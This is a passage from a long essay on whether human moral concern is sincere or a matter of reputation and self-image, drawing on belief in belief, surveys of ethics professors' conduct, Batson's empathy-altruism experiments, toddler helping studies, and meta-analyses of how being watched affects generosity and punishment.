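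| | Plans to give | When shown a record of his giving | With a friend who would not judge him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief with weak will | Means to, but keeps putting it off | Ashamed but not surprised | Admits that he should do more |
| Plain lying | None | Worried about exposure | Admits that he does not hold the view |
| Self-deception about his conduct | Thinks he already gives plenty | Surprised, and disputes the figures | Sincerely claims to be generous |
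| Belief in belief | None | Neither ashamed nor surprised | Still professes the view |

Real cases will be less clear-cut. Belief in belief usually involves some self-deception too, but the person is wrong about what he believes rather than about what he does.

His friend could also ask him to sign a standing order that starts in a year. Weak-willed people often find it easier to agree to a future sacrifice than to make one now, so someone who has been meaning to give might welcome the offer. If he only believes in belief, he will have to find another excuse for not giving.

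#### Whether moral beliefs can fail the dragon test

An obvious objection is that the dragon test works only for beliefs about what one will observe. If there is a dragon in the garage, flour or some other test will reveal it. But the claim that strangers matter as much as neighbours implies nothing about what anyone will observe. Two people who disagree about it can expect exactly the same floods and bank statements, so there seems to be no observation for the solicitor to explain away.

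The reply is that holding a moral belief does have observable effects on how the believer acts and feels. We would expect someone who thinks strangers matter as much as neighbours to make sacrifices for strangers sometimes, and to feel bad about ignoring them. The solicitor's excuses for not meeting these expectations are evidence about whether he holds the view, but not about whether the view is true.

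This reply has some merit, but unlike the dragon test, it assumes that a sincere moral judgement always comes with some motivation to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is true. A severely depressed woman may still judge that she ought to help her neighbour but feel no inclination to do so. It would be odd to conclude that she no longer believes she ought to help.

We also have to know what the speaker thinks the belief implies. A mother can think that all children matter equally and still save money only for her own, because she thinks parents have special duties. To test people fairly, we would therefore ask them what their principle requires before looking at what they do. If the solicitor agrees in advance that he ought to give something to flood victims, and then doesn't give and doesn't mind, he can't explain this by a special duty.

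### Why people might hold beliefs that do so little

An essay by Kaj Sotala, listed on the LessWrong Wiki, connects belief in belief with Kurzban's modular mind. If the part of the mind that acts as press secretary can hold a false belief while other parts hold an accurate one, a person could use each where it is useful. Sotala imagines a tribe that admires lion tamers but puts anyone who claims the skill into a cage with a lion. A false belief in one's own skill would be fatal. It would be best to believe oneself a great lion tamer when no lions are around, and to switch to a more accurate estimate when one appears. The man with the dragon seems to do something similar, since he talks as if there were a dragon but plans his excuses as if there were not.

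The solicitor is safer than the lion tamer because his friends hear what he says about strangers but rarely see what he gives them. He can profess equal concern for years without being put to the test. Sotala's account is only a hypothesis, though, and it has the same difficulty as Kurzban's, since something in the mind has to recognise a test in time.

The philosopher Daniel Williams has a theory about which beliefs people hold for social reasons. According to Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, the write-up of a podcast interview, he suggests four signs that a belief is working as a badge of membership:

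- Outsiders have little reason to hold it.
- Those who hold it advertise it widely.
- It is most common among people with the most to gain from acceptance by the group.
- It has strangely little effect on their other beliefs and their behaviour.

One of his examples is "pizzagate", a conspiracy theory from the 2016 American presidential election that linked senior Democrats to human trafficking from the basement of a pizza restaurant. Tens of thousands of people professed to believe it. Almost none seem to have called the police or gone to look, and most just left one-star reviews online.

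Williams argues that people do not simply pretend because pretending takes effort and feels inauthentic, while a false political belief rarely harms the person who holds it, since one voter's opinion changes nothing. The second reason does not apply to the solicitor, who might have to give away much of his income if he took equal concern for strangers to heart. He therefore has a motive to profess the view sincerely but keep it from affecting his finances, which makes the fourth sign especially relevant to demanding moral views. The first sign fits him less well, because people in many different groups say that everyone matters equally.

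Some professed values may not even involve belief in belief. In a poll Williams cites, 62% of Democrats said they would rather a meteor destroyed all human life than see Donald Trump re-elected. He thinks almost none of them meant it, and they presumably did not think they ought to mean it. They were using the question to show which side they were on.

#### Signals that are real beliefs

A belief can work as a signal and still be a real belief. Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, counts something as a signal only if evolution, culture or learning has shaped it to inform a receiver and so change the receiver's behaviour. Beliefs can meet this definition because people are good at working out what others think, and treat them accordingly. In the United States, people can infer that someone who denies climate change is probably a Republican. Moral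 and political opinions are better candidates for signals than a belief about the quickest way to work, which few people want to discuss, because people share these opinions, keep them for years and use them to decide whom to trust.

Funkhouser holds that signalling beliefs affect how people vote and what moral judgements they make. If he is right, we can't infer from a conviction's social usefulness that a person has only belief in belief. A student may come to think that strangers matter equally because her friends admire the view, and later give a tenth of her salary to people she will never meet. Her friends' approval explains how she acquired the belief, but she still passes every test in the table.

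#### Religious credence

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, Van Leeuwen (2014) argues that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes. Factual beliefs guide action in every setting, provide the background for our other thinking, and tend to disappear when we meet contrary evidence. Someone who believes that the water cooler is full will stop believing it when they see that it is empty. Religious credence generally lacks these features and is tied to particular occasions. People feel that they ought to have it, elaborate on it freely, and take it from special authorities.

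One of his examples comes from research by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris among the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as powerful beings when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but in other contexts treat death as the end of a person. Another comes from a study of people leaving cults. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values set off the final stage of doubt, as when a member decided that the guru had behaved immorally. If the members had held their doctrines as factual beliefs, evidence against the doctrines would probably have mattered more.

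Credence, unlike belief in belief, need not involve a mistake about oneself. A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, describes Jews who say at a Passover Seder that God spared their firstborn sons, but readily accept elsewhere that the story is historically false, so they don't have to make excuses for it. Perhaps the solicitor has a similar attitude to equal concern, which he affirms on suitable occasions as part of who he is. But Van Leeuwen's evidence is about religion, and a moral principle is harder to contrast with a factual belief, because even someone who lives by the principle can't check it by observation.

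In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy rejects the distinction. He surveys evidence that ordinary factual beliefs also guide people only in certain contexts, and that religious beliefs often guide people across many. Van Leeuwen stands by his theory in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. If Levy is right, the solicitor's failure to think of strangers when he pays his bills is weaker evidence than it seems. A driver may know that tiredness causes crashes and still not think of it at midnight with an hour to go. The solicitor, however, remains unmoved even when a friend reminds him of the strangers, which is stronger evidence against him.

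### What ethics professors say and do

Dennett and Yudkowsky developed the idea of belief in belief to explain religion, and few studies have directly tested whether people hold moral views the same way. The closest evidence concerns ethics professors, who study moral questions for a living and often take demanding positions.

For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states, and 573 replied. They asked how good or bad various acts were, and then how the professors themselves behaved. They also sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students.

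| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Giving 10% of one's income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Regularly giving blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
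| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, among those eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Not consistently answering students' emails is bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Average replies to the three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in how many had eaten it the evening before was small enough to be due to chance. The three groups of professors studied averaged 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5 on a summary score of seven kinds of behaviour, which also included voting and keeping in touch with one's mother.

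The ethicists' views were a fairly good guide to what they ate, which is evidence that they believed what they said. Among those who condemned eating meat, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. Ethicists were also about twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they never ate meat, and of the 110 people in all groups who said this, only two admitted to having eaten it the evening before. The ethicists' views were also milder than the percentages suggest. Their average rating of eating meat was 4.0 on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant morally neutral and 3 meant somewhat bad. People often do things they think are slightly bad and feel a little guilty about it, so an ethicist could sincerely hold this view and still eat meat.

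Charity is a better case for belief in belief. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked what share of income a typical professor should give. Only 9% of ethicists answered that a professor should give nothing, compared with about a quarter of each other group. Yet the correlation between what people recommended and what they said they gave was weakest among ethicists, at 0.33, and strongest among professors outside philosophy, at 0.62. The researchers also promised half the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the questionnaire. This made no difference to the ethicists' response rate, which was 59% either way.

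The professors' claims about answering emails look more like self-deception. Of the 122 professors who received all three test emails at a confirmed address and said they answered every student email, only 31% replied to all three. Most of the rest would presumably have been surprised to learn that they had not, though some professors later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised. Professors who condemned ignoring student emails replied to 63% of the test emails, and those who did not condemn it replied to 61%.

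The ethicists' views on voting matched their conduct unusually well. They voted as often as everyone else, but their ratings of how good voting is had a correlation of 0.36 with how often public records showed them voting, compared with 0.01 for professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust suggest that reflection may have led ethicists to adjust their opinions to their habits. The solicitor, by contrast, keeps the same opinion whatever he does.

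They compare this rationalisation theory with three others: that reflection improves conduct, that it affects neither conduct nor opinions, and that it leads people to moral truths they then fail to act on. They think that the evidence is against the first and that none of the others fits all the results. They also allow that ethicists might have behaved worse than other people if they had not had their training, or might reflect no more than anyone else on everyday choices.

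A different defence is that living well is not an ethicist's job. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, quotes Cohen, a former ethics columnist. Cohen compares himself to a sports writer who can't hit a curveball. He calls this a self-serving rationalisation, and adds that thinking about ethics all day made him acutely aware of his own failings, which he found demoralising. His discomfort suggests that he believed sincerely but was weak-willed. Schwitzgebel and Rust did not ask the professors whether they felt guilty or had planned to do better, so we can't tell from their survey how many were like Cohen and how many were like the solicitor.

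Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the study at German-speaking universities. According to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, they also found that ethicists had stricter views but did not behave better or more consistently overall. However, the German-speaking ethicists were more likely than their colleagues to be vegetarian.

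## The case that moral concern is genuine

Defenders of the genuine-concern view can accept that people show off, make excuses and avoid awkward facts. They claim only that concern for others is a further motive, and that it sometimes decides what people do. On this view, a solicitor who worries for days about a family whose house burned is really concerned for them, even if the same solicitor turns the page on news of a flood abroad.

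### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Adam Smith thought that Mandeville had confused the wish to be praised with the wish to be praiseworthy. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith agreed that people love praise, but held that they also want to deserve it, even if nobody ever praises them.

Smith's evidence was how people react to praise they have not earned. He thought a woman who wears make-up can take little pride in compliments on her complexion, which should only remind her of what people would think of her bare face. Someone who praises us for an act we did not do, or a motive we did not have, is praising another person, and Smith thought this should hurt more than blame. He knew that some people enjoy such praise, like the liar who entertains a company with invented adventures, and he used the word "vanity" only for them. Farrer, in *Adam Smith* (1881), explains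 how this answers Mandeville, who called people who want to earn esteem vain because they seek esteem, as vain people do.

Suppose a patient thanks a surgeon for spotting a rare infection that a nurse spotted. If the surgeon wants only thanks, she has no reason to feel uncomfortable, provided the nurse keeps quiet. If she feels uncomfortable even though she is certain that nobody will find out, she must want something else as well.

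Smith also explained why people want to deserve approval as well as receive it. A desire for approval alone would only have taught them to fake virtue and hide their vices, whereas a desire to deserve it makes them really fit to live with others. His explanation is close to Frank's theory, but it relies on a provident Nature instead of natural selection.

A self-image theorist can reply that the thanks upset the surgeon because they remind her that she missed the infection. To answer this, we would need to know whether she would be content to believe falsely that she had spotted it. A person who wants to deserve praise has a reason to find out whether she does, but if she only wants to feel deserving, she has a reason not to ask. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, the choosers who declined to click a free button showing how their choice would affect the other player look more like people who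 only want to feel deserving.

Smith's distinction is also incomplete, because the surgeon may want to be an excellent doctor, and not just to look like one, without caring much about the patient.

### Leaving when it is easy to leave

Daniel Batson, whose coin-flip experiments gave cynics some of their best evidence, spent much of his career trying to show that people do care about those they help. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) define altruism as a motive whose ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare. An ultimate goal is one a person wants for itself, not as a means to something else. Helpers may enjoy having helped, but their motive is still altruistic if the pleasure is a by-product. Altruism doesn't require sacrifice either, since a person can give a comforting hug without giving anything up.

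A single act rarely reveals a person's ultimate goal. Batson and Shaw imagine that Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to her wealthy colleague Frank. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank now knows that she wanted to go to the concert, because she chose to go without him once she could.

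According to Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, feeling sympathetic, tender or compassionate towards someone in need produces an altruistic motive. Batson calls this feeling empathy and distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling upset or anxious at the sight of suffering. A distressed person wants the distress to stop, and can achieve that by helping or by leaving, although leaving does nothing for the victim. If empathy were just another kind of distress, people who feel it should also leave when leaving is easy.

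In the classic test, Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) had 44 female students watch another student, Elaine, do a memory task while receiving random electric shocks that seemed to cause her great pain. The observers thought they were watching her over closed-circuit television, but she was acting on a videotape. After two of the ten rounds, an experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Some observers knew that if they refused they would have to watch the other eight rounds, while others knew they could leave. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each observer a questionnaire, supposedly Elaine's, with answers either very like or very unlike the observer's own. They measured the percentage of observers who offered to take the shocks.

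| | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18 | 91 |
| Hard to leave | 64 | 82 |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most observers helped only if they would otherwise have had to watch, as we would expect if they wanted to stop feeling upset. When she seemed similar, being able to leave did not reduce helping.

There were only 11 women in each group, but Batson and Shaw report that more than half a dozen experiments with this design gave the same pattern. A more serious worry is that observers who left the room would still remember Elaine. Leaving was evidently enough of an escape for those who felt little for her, but someone who felt more might expect to think about her all evening, and might take the shocks to prevent that.

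### Other things a helper might want

Batson's critics suggested several other selfish goals that empathy might produce. He and his colleagues tested these by arranging for some people to reach the selfish goal without helping.

Jim Fultz and colleagues (1986) tested whether empathy leads people to help because they have learned that it is especially shameful to feel sorry for someone and then do nothing. They gave female students a chance to help a lonely young woman, and led some of them to believe that nobody would know if they declined. Even in that group, students who felt more empathy helped more.

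The prospect of guilt is harder to remove, so Batson's group gave people excuses not to help. In one experiment, students deciding whether to give time to a young woman in need saw a pledge form listing the replies of seven earlier students. On some forms five had agreed, and on others only two. Students with little empathy helped less when most of the others had refused, while those with more empathy helped at a high rate whichever form they saw. The low-empathy students behaved like the choosers who used ignorance as an excuse to take $6, which suggests that excuses matter most to people who did not much want to help.

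Another experiment measured effort. Students could volunteer to take someone else's shocks, but only if they passed a qualifying test. Some heard that most people pass it and others that most people fail. A person who wants to avoid blame can volunteer for the hard test and then not try, since nobody can blame her for failing. When they thought the test was hard, low-empathy students did worse on it, but high-empathy students did better.

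If helpers want credit, from others or from themselves, they should be disappointed when the problem goes away without their help. Batson's group told students they would be able to spare someone a series of shocks without any sacrifice. Half later learned they would not get the chance. Among students who felt empathy, mood improved whenever the other person escaped the shocks, even by pure luck.

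The social psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed that empathy makes people sad and that helping cheers them up. If so, people who expect something else to cheer them up should have less reason to help. Schaller and Cialdini tested this in 1988 and claimed support, but admitted the evidence was weak. In two experiments by Batson's group, expecting a better mood did not change the effect of empathy. Batson and Shaw conclude that the sadness explanation is probably wrong, but acknowledge that they could be mistaken.

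A subtler suggestion is that people help to share the victim's joy at being helped. Batson's group let students choose between hearing a second interview with a person in need and hearing an interview with someone else. Experts had supposedly put the chance that the person would be much better by the second interview at 20%, 50% or 80%. If students hoped to share in good news, their interest should have risen with that chance. Students who felt empathy wanted to hear from the person more than other students did, but their interest did not rise with the chance of improvement.

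#### Feeling at one with the victim

In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues argued that the conditions that produce empathy, such as closeness and similarity, also make people feel that they overlap with the other person, and that this feeling could explain why they help. The earlier experiments had not tested this explanation. Cialdini's team asked students to imagine various people in need, from near strangers to relatives, and to rate how much they would help, how much empathy they felt, and how far they felt at one with the person. Once the team took oneness into account, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help. The Elaine experiment is open to this objection because its researchers varied empathy by making Elaine seem similar to the participants.

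Batson and colleagues replied to Cialdini the same year with two experiments in which empathy increased helping and measures of self-other overlap did not explain the increase. Their participants believed they were deciding about a real person, whereas Cialdini's only said what they would do.

It is also unclear whether oneness would make helping selfish. The student who takes Elaine's shocks does not think she is Elaine, and she knows she could avoid the pain by refusing. If "oneness" means that Elaine's pain matters to her almost as much as her own, it describes caring about Elaine. Oneness would make helping selfish only if people literally confused their own welfare with someone else's, and ratings of closeness can't show that they do.

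#### How much the experiments prove

Batson argues by elimination, so the strength of his case depends on whether he has considered all the plausible selfish goals. His evidence also comes largely from small experiments that one group of researchers ran in the 1980s. The Ten Commandments experiment failed to replicate, so we should want larger replications before relying on any particular result. But Batson's experiments used quite different methods, and a critic has to explain why high-empathy participants kept behaving as if they wanted the victim to be better off.

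Batson and Shaw also argue that these experiments remove a general reason to prefer egoism. Egoism was the simpler theory as long as selfish motives could explain all helping, since altruistic motives could explain only some of it. Once a single case requires an altruistic motive, simplicity is no longer a reason to attribute ambiguous cases, such as the gifts at Yale, to selfishness.

### What two-year-olds want

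Small children have had less time than adults to learn what wins approval, so their behaviour may show whether concern for others comes first. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) studied 36 two-year-olds. Each child twice watched a man drop something he needed, either the last can for a tower or the crayon he was drawing with, and reach for it in mild distress. Twelve children were free to hand it to him, and ten did so both times. Parents held back the other 24. For half of these children, a second adult picked the object up, and for the other half nobody did.

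The researchers measured the children's pupils, which widen with emotional arousal, before and after each scene. When nobody helped the man, the pupils were on average 11% wider afterwards. When he got help, they were only 4% wider, regardless of who helped him. Help therefore prevented most of the rise in arousal. If the children had wanted credit, seeing someone else help should have left them as aroused as seeing nobody help.

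The children may just have wanted the tower finished. Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*, found that children's arousal rose when one adult responded wrongly to another's need, but not in a control condition without a social element. This counts against a mere wish for order. Hepach (2017), in *Prosocial Arousal in Children*, lists other possibilities, including that toddlers want to join in or simply come to share the other person's goal. Pupil size can't show which explanation is right, because pupils widen with pleasant excitement as well as with distress. Batson, answering a reader on the National Humanities Center website (2009), said that much helping by children probably does not come from empathy, and so may or may not be altruistic.

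Rewards and encouragement do not seem to be what motivates toddlers to help. According to Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017), praise and material rewards do not make two-year-olds more helpful, and neither does an encouraging parent in the room, although one study of helping at home suggests otherwise. In an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 20-month-olds who had received rewards for helping later helped less than those who had not. Bénabou and Tirole would explain a similar result in adults by saying that payment makes a good deed less impressive, but that explanation is unlikely to apply to children under two.

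How plausible a signalling explanation is depends on when children start to care what others think of them. Hepach and colleagues expect this concern to develop gradually, especially in middle childhood, but other researchers have found it earlier. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) reported that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching. Botto and Rochat (2018) found that children between 14 and 24 months old were more likely to play with an attractive toy when the experimenter was not paying attention, and concluded that sensitivity to other people's evaluation is present by 24 months.

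If they are right, two-year-olds are old enough to be motivated by reputation. The comparison between the groups in the 2012 experiment is better evidence of genuine concern, because it does not depend on the children being too young for that motive. Even so, the experiment involved only a dropped crayon, and someone who helps purely out of concern at two may also have other motives by forty.

### How a taste for fairness could evolve

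Compassion for a particular person can conflict with fairness, as when a teacher gives a struggling pupil a mark he has not earned. A complete defence of genuine concern therefore has to cover fairness too. Batson and Shaw allow that someone might want justice for its own sake, a motive that would be neither altruistic nor egoistic in their terms.

In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) explain how genuine moral concern could evolve. They start from cooperation that benefits both sides, and assume that people can leave a partner for a better one. In Trivers's model of reciprocity, by contrast, two people cannot change partners, and each deters the other from cheating by threatening to cheat in return.

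Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally good fishermen catch 12 fish a day together, and one keeps 8 and gives his partner 4. The partner could spend part of the day finding someone who shares equally. He would then get 5 fish, the equal share of 6 minus one lost to the search, so he leaves. A fisherman who always gives away 8 keeps his partners but ends up with only 4 fish, fewer than he could get. Any split that gives each man between 5 and 7 fish can last. The easier it is to change partners, the narrower this range becomes, until only the equal split is left.

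The same reasoning explains why those who contribute more should get more. If two strong fishermen can catch 16 fish together, neither will accept 6 from a weaker partner when he could get 8 by splitting the catch with the other. Baumard and colleagues think this is why people have a sense of the right amount to give. Many feel they owe a beggar a few coins, but hardly anyone feels they owe him half their wealth, however much he needs it.

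Some researchers cite observations of hunter-gatherers as evidence that our ancestors could choose whom to cooperate with. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people constantly move between camps, often to get away from a quarrel. A Chenchu man in India who was selfish or violent could also leave his group, but he usually had only two or three others to join, and might find that none would keep him for long.

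People also need to know whom to choose. In a study by Pradel and colleagues (2008), 122 secondary-school students divided money anonymously and then guessed what their classmates had done. Their guesses were better than chance, and were more accurate for friends and classmates they disliked than for others. The more generous students also tended to be friends with each other. The study is closer to Frank's example of the lost envelope than experiments with strangers are, because the students were judging people they knew.

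#### Where it differs from the honest-signal account

Baumard and colleagues agree with Frank that moral feelings evolved because they attracted partners, but disagree about what a person has to display. Frank thinks it is the feeling itself, while Jordan and colleagues think it is a costly signal. In Baumard and colleagues' mutualistic theory, a person needs only a record of fair dealing, which is what the partner wanted anyway. People sending costly signals might compete in generosity, since a larger signal can be more impressive, but in the mutualistic model partners exploit someone who regularly gives more than a fair share.

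However, partner choice does not guarantee a sincere taste for fairness. Baumard and colleagues' favourite animal example is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish but would rather eat their mucus. Larger fish swim away from cleaners that bite, and cleaners behave better when another potential client is nearby, so the cooperation that partner choice produces here depends on an audience.

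Unlike cleaner fish, humans talk about each other and read intentions. Someone who is fair only when it matters has to judge correctly every time whether others will find out, and one mistake may lose them partners for years. A person who likes being fair does not have to make that judgement. Baumard and colleagues hold that a preference for reliable partners selects for the dispositions that make people reliable. That is plausible if mistakes were common and serious, but the theory includes no estimate of how common they were.

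The theory also leaves out part of what people mean by fairness. *From partner choice to equity*, Warneken's commentary on the article, argues that human fairness typically includes setting merit aside to help those in need. An injured fisherman who can no longer catch anything has little to offer a partner, yet many people would think it unfair to let him starve. To explain this, Baumard and colleagues also need something like Batson's empathy, and they accept that people may have altruistic dispositions alongside mutualistic ones.

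### What a hidden aim would have to predict

A defender of the hidden-motive reading can accept every result so far and attribute it to an unconscious wish for a good reputation. The women who took Elaine's shocks would sincerely deny any such wish, but Kurzban's press-secretary account predicts the same denial from people who have it. Batson and Shaw agree that people can have goals without knowing it, so a sincere denial does not answer the objection.

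Their account of goals does limit it. A person with a goal looks for another route when the first is blocked, and stops if they reach the goal another way. Neither response requires awareness, so a genuine unconscious aim has to show up in what the person does.

Suppose a woman visits an elderly neighbour every Sunday, and her hidden aim is to be well thought of in the street. If organising the street party would bring her the same esteem for less trouble, she should visit less often. She should mind if another visitor gets the credit, even when the old man is equally happy. If his niece moves in to look after him and the neighbours never notice, the woman should keep visiting. If she instead wants him to be less lonely, she should keep visiting even when the party would earn her the same esteem more easily, not much mind who gets the credit, and feel free to stay at home once he has company.

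Real people will fall somewhere in between, and the differences may take months to appear because habits persist after the reasons for them are gone. But the claim that someone has a hidden aim is a serious hypothesis if it predicts even a gradual change, and it could be true of this woman but not her sister.

The hypothesis becomes empty if its defender says the aim never adjusts to any of these things because the woman's mind treats every act as if it might affect her reputation. In every situation, she would then do exactly what someone who cared about the old man would do. Reputation may be the function of her concern, but calling it her motive would add nothing to the claim that she wants him to be less lonely.

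## Whether moral conduct depends on an audience

Suppose a driver scrapes a parked car late at night on an empty street. She can anonymously push £100 through the owner's letterbox or drive away.

The hidden-motive reading predicts that the driver will leave, because an anonymous payment impresses nobody. On the self-image account she may well pay, but she may also choose not to check for a scratch, as people in the wiggle-room experiments chose not to learn how their decision affected someone else. Frank's honest-signal account predicts that a trustworthy driver will pay, since nobody would value a sense of guilt that worked only when others were watching. The genuine-concern view predicts the same, and also that she would be relieved to hear that the owner was about to scrap the car. A driver with only belief in belief will leave without guilt and later condemn people who drive off.

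All these accounts allow that a witness could make some difference. A driver who cares about the owner may also care what the neighbours think, and pay more readily if one is watching. The useful measure is therefore how much good conduct remains without witnesses.

### How much observers matter

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. Each study compared a control group with people whose behaviour was more visible to others, or who had reason to feel watched. The average correlation between observation and generous or cooperative behaviour was 0.141 (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175).

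If an observed group and an unobserved group were the same size and half of all the people gave, a correlation of 0.141 would mean that about 57% gave in public and 43% in private. The private rate would then be about three quarters of the public rate, close to the four in five implied by the Yale figures.

Results varied widely between studies. The standard deviation of the underlying effects was 0.179, which is larger than the average effect. If those effects follow a normal distribution, observers would make no difference, or make people less generous, in about a fifth of settings.

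Signalling theories predict that observers will matter most when they can do something for the giver later. Some results fit this prediction. The correlation was 0.248 when participants expected their behaviour to affect how others would treat them within the experiment, and 0.119 when they did not. It was also higher in repeated games (0.269) than in single ones (0.106). But it was higher for passive observers, who neither took part nor ran the study (0.352), than for other participants (0.154), who could reward or punish and whom Bradley and colleagues had expected to be the most effective audience. Only 12 studies used passive observers, and in one of them they stood directly behind the participants, so close scrutiny may explain the difference. When the researchers considered all the significant influences together, only repetition still had a clear effect.

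Observation mattered less outside the laboratory (a correlation of 0.077) than inside it (0.170). Bradley and colleagues suggest this is because researchers can more tightly control who sees what in a laboratory. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary life, where people are often unsure who is watching.

The meta-analysis showed no sign of publication bias, but such checks can miss it. Registered reports give better protection because a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data. Lange, Brick and Dewitte (2020) used this format in *Green when seen?* to test whether real observers make people conserve energy. Participants repeatedly chose between finishing the session sooner and wasting less electricity from a bank of LED lights. The researchers found no support for an effect of being observed. One study can't overturn 134 other results, and perhaps few people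 would admire a stranger for staying longer in a laboratory to save electricity. But the result suggests that an audience has little effect on some kinds of good behaviour.

### The rise and fall of the watching eyes

The most famous evidence about audiences comes from an experiment with no real audience. In 2006, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that people using an honesty box in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when a picture of eyes hung nearby as in weeks when the picture showed flowers. A year earlier, Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler had reported that subtle cues of being watched made people more generous in an anonymous game.

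These results seemed to support the hidden-motive reading in a way that experiments with real observers cannot. Nobody thinks a photograph can tell colleagues who took milk without paying. If it still changed what people paid, some part of the mind must respond to signs of an audience whatever the person believes, as Kurzban's modular theory predicts.

The effect of pictures of eyes on generosity shrank as evidence accumulated. Bradley and colleagues describe a 2013 meta-analysis by Nettle and others, in which the pictures made people more likely to give something but did not affect how much they gave. In the same year, Adam Sparks and Pat Barclay reported that the pictures increased generosity only briefly. Stefanie Northover and colleagues found no overall effect on generosity in two meta-analyses published in 2017.

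Bradley and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.100 for studies in which people only felt watched. They explain that this group included studies that Northover's team had excluded and studies that used other methods, such as a sentence-completion task that put people in a public or private frame of mind. A small effect of feeling watched may therefore exist. But the effect of pictures of eyes is too unreliable to show that concern for reputation influences people without their awareness. The evidence that real observers matter does not depend on those pictures.

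### Punishing someone who wronged a stranger

A bystander who punishes a cheat gives something up and gets nothing from the victim in return, so concern for reputation is a natural explanation for the punishment. Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien tested this explanation in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (2007).

In the larger of two experiments, 87 students at the University of Pennsylvania learned about a game from an earlier session. One player had cooperated, and the other had responded by taking all of the $30 at stake. Each student had $10 and could spend any of it to reduce the defector's earnings by $3 for every dollar. In the anonymous condition, students put the money for punishment in a sealed envelope and dropped it into a bin on the way out. Others had to count the money in front of an experimenter, or stand up and announce the amount to a room of about 15 students.

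| Who would know | Share who punished | Average spent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% | $1.06 |
| One experimenter | 65% | $2.54 |
| Experimenters and other students | 67% | $3.17 |

A single observer produced most of the increase in spending, and the further rise with a roomful of students could have been due to chance. About a third of the spending remained when nobody would know. One student in the anonymous condition saw no reason not to keep as much money as possible, but still felt that they "should start deducting at least a little".

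An earlier experiment with 43 students gave a less clear result. The share who punished was 38% in private and 47% in front of an experimenter, and the planned test narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference became significant only when the researchers compared how many students had spent more than half their money.

No student in the larger experiment wrote that they had punished because someone was watching. They may have been unwilling to admit it or, as Kurzban and colleagues also suggest, unaware of it. Independent raters found that observed students wrote somewhat angrier comments than anonymous ones, so being watched may have made students feel angrier, not just act angrier.

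Victims of unfair treatment seem to depend less on an audience when they punish. Kurzban and colleagues cite an experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick (1995), in which people gave up money to punish someone who had treated them unfairly, and did so about as often when the experimenter could not know. Krasnow et al. (2016) connect punishment by victims with punishment by bystanders, proposing that bystanders who punish are showing how they would respond if someone wronged them. Krasnow et al. doubt the popular explanation that such punishment evolved to keep members contributing to the group, because it relies on questionable assumptions about human evolution.

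#### Being watched and being chosen

If people punish or help others in order to attract partners, they should do more when someone is about to choose between them and a rival. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, tested this online with 2,253 participants. Of these, 902 had 50 cents each. If another participant divided money unfairly, some could spend up to 45 cents to reduce that person's earnings, and others could spend up to 45 cents to compensate the person who had received too little.

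Participants then played a trust game like the one Jordan and colleagues used, in which a new partner sent the money. In one version, the partner knew nothing about the earlier decision. In another, the partner knew about it but could not choose whom to play with. In the last, the partner knew about it and chose between two candidates.

The researchers estimate that participants spent about 5 cents more when the partner would know, and about 8 cents more when the partner would also choose. The 3-cent difference could easily have been chance, so competition did not clearly increase the effect of being observed, though earlier studies had found that it did. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that their prize may have been too small, since a partner who chose someone could still send them nothing.

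Spending nothing was the most common decision, made by 57.6% of the 443 people who could punish and 28.5% of the 459 who could help. On average, people spent 9 cents on punishment and 16 cents on help. If the three versions had similar numbers of participants, these figures imply that people spent around 12 cents on helping even when the next partner would not know, so most of the help did not depend on that partner.

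The researchers had not preregistered their predictions, and about a third of the participants who could help or punish misunderstood at least one question about the incentives. Excluding these participants did not change the main results.

#### How often bystanders really punish

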